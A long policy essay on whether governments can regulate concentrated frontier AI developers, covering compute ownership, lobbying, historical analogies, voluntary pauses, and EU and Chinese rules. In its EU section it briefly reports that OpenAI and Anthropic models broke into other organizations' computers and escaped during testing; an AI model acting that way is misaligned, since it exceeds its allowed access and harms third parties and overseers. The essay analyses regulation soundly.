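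Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its use, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of the market for renting out computers over the internet (the cloud), Microsoft had 19% and Google had 16% (Haranas, *Cloud Market Share Q3*, 2026). In the second quarter, the Taiwanese company TSMC had a record 72.5% of the market for making chips that other companies design (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026).

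Antitrust officials measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding up the squares. Ten companies with 10% each score 1,000, and a monopoly scores 10,000. Under the 2023 federal merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. The cloud market scores about 1,350 on Haranas's figures, while TSMC's share alone puts contract chipmaking above 5,200.

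### The argument that governments can't regulate these companies

The pessimistic argument has four premises:

1. The companies understand frontier models much better than officials do, so officials depend on them for the facts.
2. The economy and the armed forces depend on the companies, so governments avoid hurting them.
3. A few companies with a lot at stake organize better than millions of people who each have a little at stake.
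4. A company that dislikes a rule can leave, or delay the rule until it is out of date.

If all four are true, governments will rarely pass strict rules and will struggle to enforce those they do. Some of the companies' leaders accept parts of this. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listing AI companies among the risks of AI because they control large data centers and "have the greatest expertise" in using frontier models.

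### Can officials know enough?

Anthropic spends far more on computing than the US and British governments have given their AI testing bodies. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for the federal testing body that later became CAISI, an amount Anthropic now spends in a little over two hours. Britain's AI Security Institute began in 2023 with £100 million, which would cover Anthropic's computing for little more than a day.

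But checking a model costs far less than training it and running it for millions of customers, so a regulator doesn't need to match a company's computing budget. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes drug companies run most trials and hand over the data, which its reviewers check for flaws. A law could put the burden of proof on AI developers in the same way. A developer might still choose tests that make its model look good, so officials would need enough staff to design some tests themselves.

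Governments could pay for that staff by charging the companies. Drug companies have paid review fees to the FDA since 1992, which let it hire more reviewers and make decisions much faster. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of about $105 billion by August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). A fee of 0.1% would raise about $105 million a year from those two companies alone. Salaries are harder to fix, since a good AI researcher can earn several times the normal federal maximum. Congress has let some bank regulators pay above the usual scale for a similar reason and could do the same for AI.

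Officials also need access to companies' internal test results and engineers, which money can't buy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei writes that the company has started working with the embedded outside evaluators it promised in September, and he wants the law to require this of every frontier developer. Evaluators with this access don't have to rely on what the company chooses to publish. While the arrangement is voluntary, however, a company can end an evaluator's access after an unwelcome finding. Companies therefore know more than regulators partly because no law makes them share what they know.

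### How much does the economy depend on AI companies?

*The Market as Prison* (1982), by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, is a classic account of structural power. If a government adopts a policy that businesses dislike, each may invest less and hire fewer people simply because it expects lower profits. The economy slows, voters blame the government, and officials learn to avoid such policies.

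Legislators who frighten AI investors may also shrink their constituents' retirement savings, because many Americans own technology shares through retirement accounts. The sums in AI are large enough for this to matter. Epoch AI expected worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, equivalent to about 3% of US economic output. On 5 November, two days after the midterms, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell more than 5%. NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) attributes the fall to investors' fear that Congress and the states would crack down on AI and data centers.

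The same sell-off is evidence against the claim that AI companies are beyond the reach of regulators. Investors who believed that would have had no reason to sell when the Democrats won. The sellers apparently thought governments could still cost these companies a lot of money. They also had other worries, including whether spending on AI would ever pay off, and nobody can be sure why a market fell on a particular day.

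The losses also did not visibly make politicians back down. Two weeks later, Representative Lori Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act to let states keep stricter rules. She is only one legislator, and Congress had not voted on anything, so better evidence will come in 2027.

How much structural power protects a company also depends on the rule. A national ban on new data centers would end a great deal of investment, but a requirement to let outsiders test each model would not, so a government that fears a recession has a good reason to avoid only the ban. If testing cost Anthropic $100 million a year, that would be about 0.25% of the nearly $40 billion a year it now spends on computing.

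The armed forces also depend on the industry more than on any single company, as the Pentagon showed when it turned to OpenAI after its dispute with Anthropic. Further concentration could leave the Pentagon without another supplier to turn to.

### Do small groups always win?

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group can defeat a much larger one. Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five developers $100 million a year and prevent $10 of harm a year to each of 340 million Americans. The rule would cost $500 million a year and prevent $3.4 billion in harm, so the public should want it. But each company would be willing to spend $5 million on lobbyists to stop it, while few people would give up a weekend to protect $10, especially when they would get the same benefit if others did the campaigning.

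Olson's theory explains a good deal about AI lobbying, including why six companies employed more than 300 federal lobbyists early in 2026. It applies best when everyone in the small group wants the same thing. AI companies often want different things, and in the 2026 elections their leaders and investors paid for rival campaigns.

The theory also helps explain which members of the public organized. A family living next to a planned data center could face years of noise and a less valuable house, so its stake is much larger than $10. Residents in dozens of towns campaigned against data centers, and nearly all of them won in November. The benefits of an audit law, by contrast, are spread thinly over the whole population, and supporters of such laws have relied more on wealthy donors and professional advocacy groups.

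### Can companies leave or stall?

Moving headquarters rarely frees a developer from a law that applies wherever the developer offers its models. A developer that left the United States altogether would give up its largest customers and the country with the most AI computing power. A threat to leave a single city or state is more credible.

Stalling is the more serious problem, because AI changes quickly. Our World in Data estimates that the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. If lawsuits and lobbying delay a rule by two years, the largest models may by then take about 18 times as much computation to train, and the rule's tests and thresholds may no longer suit them.

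Legislators can make stalling less useful by letting an agency update a law's technical details without a new statute. California's SB 53 does this only in part. A state department recommends new definitions every year, but the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

### The argument that concentration helps regulators

A government can supervise companies closely when there are only a handful of them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. Putting 20 evaluators inside each of the five developers in Epoch AI's data would take 100 people. New York City couldn't do anything similar for its law on hiring tools, because it doesn't know which employers use them.

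Frontier developers can also easily afford to comply. A law that cost OpenAI and Anthropic $50 million a year each would take about 0.1% of their combined revenue. Legislators who regulate restaurants or farms have to worry about closing thousands of small businesses, but those who regulate AI can largely avoid that problem by exempting small developers, as California did.

The physical side of AI gives regulators another advantage. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues identify four properties that make computing power easier to govern than data or algorithms:

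- Officials can detect it. A large training run needs thousands of chips, which draw a lot of electricity and give off heat.
- They can exclude people from it. A government can stop a shipment of chips at a border, whereas anyone who learns an algorithm can copy it.
- They can quantify it. An inspector can count the chips in a building and estimate the most calculations they could do in a month.
- Its supply chain is concentrated. A few companies design and make nearly all advanced AI chips.

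Export controls on chips work only because so few companies can make the most advanced ones. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print these chips, and TSMC makes most of the chips. The US government can restrict sales of chips made in Taiwan because their production uses American technology. But American officials share this control with others. According to *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026), TSMC has become increasingly open about the bargaining power it gets from its manufacturing lead. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments also have their own interests. American states and cities have almost no say over the chip supply.

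Cloud companies are another possible point of control. Because OpenAI and Anthropic rent their computing power, Congress could forbid cloud companies to rent large amounts of it to any developer that hasn't passed an audit. The Biden administration proposed a milder rule in January 2024, which would have made cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers and report large training runs, but it left office without finishing the rule. But some cloud companies compete with their customers. Google, for instance, rents chips to Anthropic and builds rival models, so a law shouldn't let Google judge whether Anthropic has complied.

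An inspector can't tell what a company's chips are being used for just by counting them. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that each developer disclose how it divides its computing power and have an independent auditor check the figures. In their hypothetical example, a developer uses 64% for research that makes models more capable, 19% for serving customers and 4% for other research, such as safety. The government could then limit the share used for research that makes models more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay rapid AI self-improvement by about a year, though they doubt that a year would be enough.

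Such a cap would be much easier to enforce on five developers than on five hundred. But these advantages help only after a government has passed a law, and concentration may make passing one harder.

### Cars gave way quickly, cigarettes didn't

In 1965 the American car industry was at least as concentrated as AI development is now, with four companies making more than 90% of the cars sold in the country. General Motors was among the largest companies in the world, and the carmakers had a long record of resisting federal safety standards. That November the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a book about dangerous car designs. General Motors hired detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologize before a Senate committee in March 1966. By September Congress had passed a federal car safety law with no votes against it.

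Olson's theory leaves out people like Nader, who are willing to organize on behalf of millions who won't do it themselves. But the carmakers still had influence. Regulators proposed a rule in 1969 that would have led to airbags in new cars. In 1971 two Ford executives complained to President Nixon in person, and his administration delayed the rule. Airbags didn't become compulsory in all new cars until the late 1990s.

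Cigarette makers held out for much longer. Six companies sold nearly all American cigarettes in 1964, when the Surgeon General, the government's chief public-health doctor, reported that smoking causes lung cancer. The next year, Congress required a mild warning label on packs and barred states from requiring a different one. The FDA tried to regulate cigarettes in the 1990s, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never given it the authority. Congress granted that authority in 2009, after the largest company, Philip Morris, broke with its competitors and supported the law. Within three months, the FDA had banned most flavored cigarettes.

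The car and tobacco industries were both concentrated, so concentration can't explain why tobacco companies held out for 45 years and carmakers lost within ten months. One important difference is that people kept buying cars after seat belts were added. Nobody knew how to make a safe cigarette, so any effective policy would have meant selling fewer. AI developers can accept audits and incident reports, as carmakers accepted seat belts. They would probably fight a cap on research or a ban on superintelligence much harder, because either would threaten what they are trying to build.

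### What open-weight models change

No regulator can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so counting frontier developers can overstate how easy AI is to control. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025.

Suppose a closed model can find serious flaws in hospital software, and the government requires its developer to block requests to do this. If the four-month gap applies to this skill, anyone with suitable hardware may be able to get the same help from an open-weight model four months later. The rule would still be useful, because hospitals could fix their software in the meantime, but it would not permanently keep criminals from getting this help. The four-month gap is an average, and it may be larger or smaller for a particular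 dangerous skill.

Regulators can act before a developer publishes a model, for example by requiring tests of whether it could help someone make biological weapons. This works only if they have authority over the developer, and several leading developers are Chinese. The US government could forbid American cloud companies to host a dangerous Chinese model, but people could still run it abroad or on their own machines.

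*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to learn from and less to steal. If this is right, strict rules at the frontier would delay open-weight models too. Chinese companies do have less money of their own. The six leading ones earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. But nobody has tested the argument by slowing American AI, and Chinese developers might respond by relying more on their own research.

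### Can the companies slow themselves down?

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually most expensive stage of training, when a model learns from an enormous amount of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the explanation that Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's parameters against theft and to improve its alignment, and that no safety incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

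It may matter a great deal to Anthropic's competitive position, but it probably matters little to when dangerous AI arrives. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the median delay to dangerous capabilities would be two to three days, according to *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

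Amodei also wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model in their own AI research. The aim is to slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how long such waits would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI).

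| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (60–90 days for Lifland) | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

Gould and Bostock explain that a company can keep working with its previous model, which is only slightly worse. Their estimates agree fairly well with Lifland's, but they used the same group's model of AI progress, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. All the figures are very uncertain.

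In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) hoped in September that a slower pace would provide "an extra year or two" (quoted in Gould and Bostock). None of these measures comes close to that. No official could have ordered or prevented the delay, so Anthropic evidently has great control over its own timetable, but it has much less over the industry's.

The companies face the same collective action problem that Olson described for the public. Everyone would benefit from a slower and safer pace, but a company that slows down alone bears the whole burden and may lose its place to a competitor. Five companies should find it easier to agree than 340 million people. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers commit to common limits until they can understand and monitor AI behavior better. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model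 predicts text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that such limits would help but warns that companies could game them. For example, a model that never learned the letter Z could score badly on ordinary text and still be very capable.

An agreement among competitors to hold back their products can also break antitrust law. The Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements and gives the participants a defense against antitrust suits. Companies that want to slow down together may therefore need the government's help, which gives officials something to bargain with.

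### Unable or unwilling?

The lack of a federal AI law is weak evidence that the federal government can't regulate AI companies, because it has hardly tried. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Republicans in Congress followed President Trump, who had dismissed calls for regulation. When the federal government has used its powers, it has affected companies. The Biden administration ordered them to report large training runs, and the Trump administration shut Anthropic out of military contracts.

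Some governments are unable to regulate frontier AI, as Bloomington was with superintelligence. California can do so only partly, because it can pass laws on frontier developers but has little means of checking whether they obey.

A government may be unwilling to regulate AI companies because they have power over it, but outsiders can rarely tell whether this is the reason. If Trump would have supported strict rules but feared a stock market crash, the companies had leverage over him. They didn't if he simply believed that rules would help China, though their lobbyists may have encouraged that belief.

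The distinction between a government that is unwilling to regulate and one that is unable to still matters for anyone who wants stricter regulation. An election can replace unwilling officials, but new officials also need a statute, trained staff and access to the companies. These take years to put in place, so a government that is unwilling for long enough may be unable to regulate when it becomes willing.

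### Antitrust, licensing or public ownership?

Antitrust law deals with concentration directly. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that, as with American railroads, a crash could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After the panic of 1893, railroads with about a quarter of the country's track went bankrupt, and bankers such as J. P. Morgan combined many of them into larger systems. Blocking similar mergers in AI would keep several suppliers in the market, so a government could still refuse one company's terms.

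Breaking up existing developers is a worse idea if the goal is safety. Splitting OpenAI in two would weaken its lobbying, but the government would have another developer to supervise, and the two halves would have to race each other. Antitrust cases are also slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and a judge did not decide on remedies until September 2025. A more promising target is cloud owners' power over the developers they host. Anthropic has agreed to pay xAI, a direct competitor, up to $15 billion a year to rent data-center capacity, according to Epoch AI. Officials could prevent xAI from using this dependence to weaken Anthropic.

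Licensing would leave a few companies dominant, but any developer would need the government's permission before training or releasing a model above some threshold, much as a power company needs a license to run a nuclear reactor. Amodei supports something close to this. He wants officials to be able to block releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk to the public, through a defined process that prevents arbitrary decisions. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power but thinks contested judgment calls are unavoidable, because nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well. Licensing can keep newcomers out, though few could afford to train a frontier model anyway.

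Public ownership would let the government direct AI developers as their owner. Buying the leading developers would be very expensive, as Anthropic alone hoped for a valuation above $2 trillion. The government could buy smaller stakes, as it did in 2025 when it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, but a small shareholder can't decide how a company tests its products. A government that profits from AI may also regulate it less strictly. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split it up, partly because critics thought promotion had weakened regulation.

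Licensing fits the problem best of the three, because it takes advantage of there being few developers and doesn't depend on changing who owns them. It would work only if the regulator could judge the evidence, and public money could help more with that than with buying shares. In 2023 a federal task force proposed a national computing service for researchers, costing $2.6 billion over six years. Anthropic now spends that much on computing in less than a month. The service would be far too small to compete with frontier developers, but it could help universities and public agencies train the people who check those developers' models.

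## How is power over AI companies divided in the European Union and China?

The European Union (EU) and China both have binding rules for developers of general-purpose AI models. The United States has no such rules at the national level. A company can release a model in the EU without asking permission, but the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can inspect the model, fine the company or order the model off the market. In China a company must register a chatbot with the government before offering it to the public.

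### Who enforces the EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 applies in all 27 member states. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and national authorities enforce most of the rules for products that other companies build on those models. If a Spanish bank uses an OpenAI model to build a tool that screens loan applicants, the AI Office supervises the model and a Spanish authority supervises the tool. When a company builds a product on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office normally supervises both.

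A national authority that suspects ChatGPT of breaking the rules can ask the AI Office to take action. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, requires the office to say within four months whether it will, and to give reasons if it won't.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the duties of model developers. All developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. The act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

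These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

The Commission can also test a model itself. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials demand a model's parameters and the same access that the developer's employees have. They can also make the developer turn off logging of the testers' activity. In an emergency, they can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if they have preliminary evidence of a violation and see a risk of serious damage. In the United States, a developer can refuse to let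 CAISI test its model.

### What the Commission has done so far

Until its enforcement powers began in August 2026, the Commission depended on companies' goodwill. That spring it wanted access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI had offered access to a new model of its own, but The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic without the same success. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that officials were due to travel to San Francisco in late May to ask again. A Commission spokesperson told IAPP that the EU would get access, if needed, once it could enforce the rules. The Commission has apparently not yet used its powers to force any developer to give it access to a model.

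On 24 August the European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of the most advanced models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

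OpenAI and Anthropic then had to explain how their models had broken into other organizations' computers that summer. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that both companies had already volunteered documents that the AI Office found insufficient. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission was asking in November how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

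On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Apparently it had not fined any model developer under the act by then.

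The Commission may have trouble winning such a case. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both companies' models escaped during tests. Officials could argue that the companies had failed in their duty to assess risks, and this argument would be stronger if any of the models involved was already on sale in Europe. But the Act mostly covers products rather than experiments, so it might not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which also fell outside California's narrow definition of an incident.

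It is also unclear how well the EU's reporting system worked. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). But Commission officials told reporters that both companies had informed them before going public, Euronext reported.

The AI Office is small for its job. It had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has asked for 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. The office still has far more staff than New York City assigned to its hiring law, and it can concentrate on a few large developers.

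### Who shaped the Code of Practice

The act describes developers' duties in general terms, so the Commission had independent experts write a voluntary Code of Practice on how to meet them. Nearly 1,000 people and organizations took part between autumn 2024 and July 2025. Model developers also attended separate workshops with the experts who led the drafting. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that this gave the companies better access than everyone else. In April 2025 the US government wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft.

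Early drafts required developers to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but the third draft, in March 2025, made this optional. Companies' access to the process doesn't prove that they caused the change. The final code is still stricter than California's SB 53. Developers must generally let independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, and they have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

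Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed the code, according to Soares. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the AI Act but must show compliance another way. Euronews (2025) reported that companies outside the code could expect more scrutiny. The Commission therefore has some leverage even over a company that rejects its voluntary rules, while President Trump lacks such leverage over companies that stayed out of his September accord.

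### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or controlling the safety of a medical device. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The Digital Omnibus took effect six days before the first of these dates and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

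The official reason, that neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready, is credible. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be its contact point for enforcement, although the deadline had been August 2025. A company would also struggle to prove that its hiring software meets an unfinished standard.

But companies and governments had also been pushing for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the rules for high-risk uses and general-purpose models. The French and German leaders later supported postponing the high-risk rules. Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies, and the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the Commission had been discussing changes to the AI Act with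 his administration.

The companies got only part of what they wanted, because the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule. This counts against the theory that American pressure drove the whole amendment, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had the most to gain from delaying the rules on models. The omnibus also moved machinery out of the AI Act's main rules and into a separate machinery law, as German machine builders had urged. This smaller change is better evidence of industry influence.

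The omnibus also made some rules stricter. It banned AI tools that create fake nude images of real people without their consent, months after xAI's chatbot caused an international scandal by producing such images. This fits Culpepper's theory that companies do worse when the public pays attention.

American pressure could still affect enforcement. In July 2026, when the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. If he responded to a fine against OpenAI with tariffs on European cars, Europe could lose far more than it collected from the fine. California doesn't face the threat of tariffs, though the administration has threatened states' federal grants.

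### What European countries and cities can still do

The AI Act mostly prevents member states from setting stricter rules, so they generally can't add their own safety tests for AI models. They can still give workers more protection from AI at work, and they can restrict police use of face recognition further than the act does.

National authorities have more freedom under other laws. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company made ChatGPT unavailable in the country. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI added privacy information, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check. OpenAI changed its product to get back into a single country, which is good evidence of leverage. But Italy could act alone partly because OpenAI had no European headquarters at the time. The company has since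 opened one in Dublin, so Ireland's regulator now usually leads cross-border privacy cases involving OpenAI.

European towns also have power over data centers. In the Dutch town of Zeewolde, a local party that opposed a planned Meta data center won the council election in March 2022, and Meta abandoned the project a few months later. As in the United States, the dispute was about land and electricity, not about how Meta develops AI.

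### How China registers AI models

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and six other agencies issued rules for generative AI in July 2023. Services that could influence public opinion, which in practice include most public chatbots, must pass a security assessment and register. A company applies to the CAC's provincial office, which reviews the documents and tests the model before sending the application to the national regulator. By the end of 2024, the CAC had registered 302 services. A company that builds an app on someone else's registered model normally needs only a simpler registration with the provincial office.

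The tests mostly concern content. A technical standard from 2024 covers 31 risks, from undermining state power to discrimination and violations of privacy. The company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of 1,000. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. It can refuse no more than 5% of harmless ones, so a company can't pass by building a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything sensitive.

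The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials had tested one company's model in its conference room in Hangzhou. An employee said the model failed the first time for reasons that weren't very clear, so the company asked its peers for advice. A regulator that can delay a product without explaining why has a lot of leverage, because the company has to guess what would satisfy it and may censor more than the rules require.

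Registration applies to services that a company offers to the public in mainland China. A developer can train and test a model privately without registering it, so registration would not have caught a break-in like the one during OpenAI's testing. Other Chinese laws do ban hacking.

Chinese companies have some power over regulation. An April 2023 draft of the rules would have made developers guarantee that their training data was accurate, which critics said nobody could do. The final version requires them to take effective measures to improve the data's quality, and it exempts models that a company doesn't offer to the public. Lobbying may not have been the main reason for these changes, because the government wanted a strong AI industry and the national economic planning agency was among the bodies that issued the final rules.

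Local offices of the CAC can punish violations themselves. In 2024 a district office in Chongqing suspended text generation on an AI writing website for 15 days because the site had produced prohibited content. The national regulator handles the biggest cases. In 2022 it fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for violating data laws, about twice the maximum EU fine for a developer with $20 billion in revenue.

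### How Chinese cities compete for AI companies

Shenzhen and Shanghai both adopted AI regulations in 2022, before China issued national rules on generative AI. Both city regulations are meant mainly to promote the industry. Shenzhen lets companies try out low-risk products that meet international standards when China has no standard of its own. Shanghai lets officials list minor violations they will not punish, but it also requires a compliance review for high-risk AI products.

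The cities also offer subsidies. In July 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan (about $84 million) in vouchers that companies can spend on computing power. Shenzhen offers up to 500 million yuan a year in similar vouchers for training models. A startup can compare these offers and move, much as a data-center developer compares American counties, which gives AI companies bargaining power over cities.

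Subsidies give Chinese cities much less power over the national government than over companies. Shenzhen can subsidize a company's chatbot, but it can't excuse the company from registering it. City leaders also depend on the Communist Party for promotion, so they have good reason to attract AI companies and little reason to defy Beijing about content. Still, a provincial regulator may be tempted to go easy on a company that its province subsidizes. The national regulator's final review guards against this only if it does more than approve what the province sends.

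### What outsiders can't check

The CAC publishes the names of registered services, but not their test results or the applications it rejects. Anyone can see the effect of the content rules by asking a Chinese chatbot about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. It is much harder to find out how carefully officials test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

Company influence is also harder to trace in China than in California, where the legislature published each version of SB 53 and listed the groups that opposed it. Chinese agencies often publish drafts, but Chinese companies rarely criticize the government openly or challenge it in court. The lack of public conflict could mean that companies obey, or that they settle disagreements with officials in private.

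### Who can block a release, who can fine and what lower governments may add

| | European Union | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model's release? | The Commission, if it finds a violation or has preliminary evidence of one in an emergency | The CAC, by refusing to register a public service | No official has general authority to do so |
| Who can fine a developer? | The Commission, and national regulators under other laws such as privacy law | The CAC and its local offices | Mainly states; the Federal Trade Commission in limited cases |
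| What may lower governments add? | Little on the safety of models, but national privacy enforcement and local planning decisions | Subsidies, trials and local rules that don't conflict with national ones | Their own rules, within limits set by the Constitution, Congress and, for cities, the state |

China's power to block a release is the easiest to use, because a company can't legally launch a public chatbot until officials act. In the EU, officials have to build a case while the company keeps selling the model. The American licensing proposals would work more like China's system, but a license could depend on safety tests instead of political content, and a company could challenge a refusal in an independent court.

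Unlike California's fines, the EU's are large enough to matter to a frontier developer. But a developer that expects the Commission to avoid a conflict with Trump may give them much less weight. The first case against OpenAI or Anthropic will therefore show other developers how seriously to take the 3% limit on fines.

American states have more freedom to regulate frontier developers than EU member states or Chinese provinces, mostly because Congress has not passed a law that overrides state laws. If Congress enacted the FRONTIER Act with a federal ceiling, California, much like Italy, could not write its own rules for frontier models but could still act against their developers under older laws.
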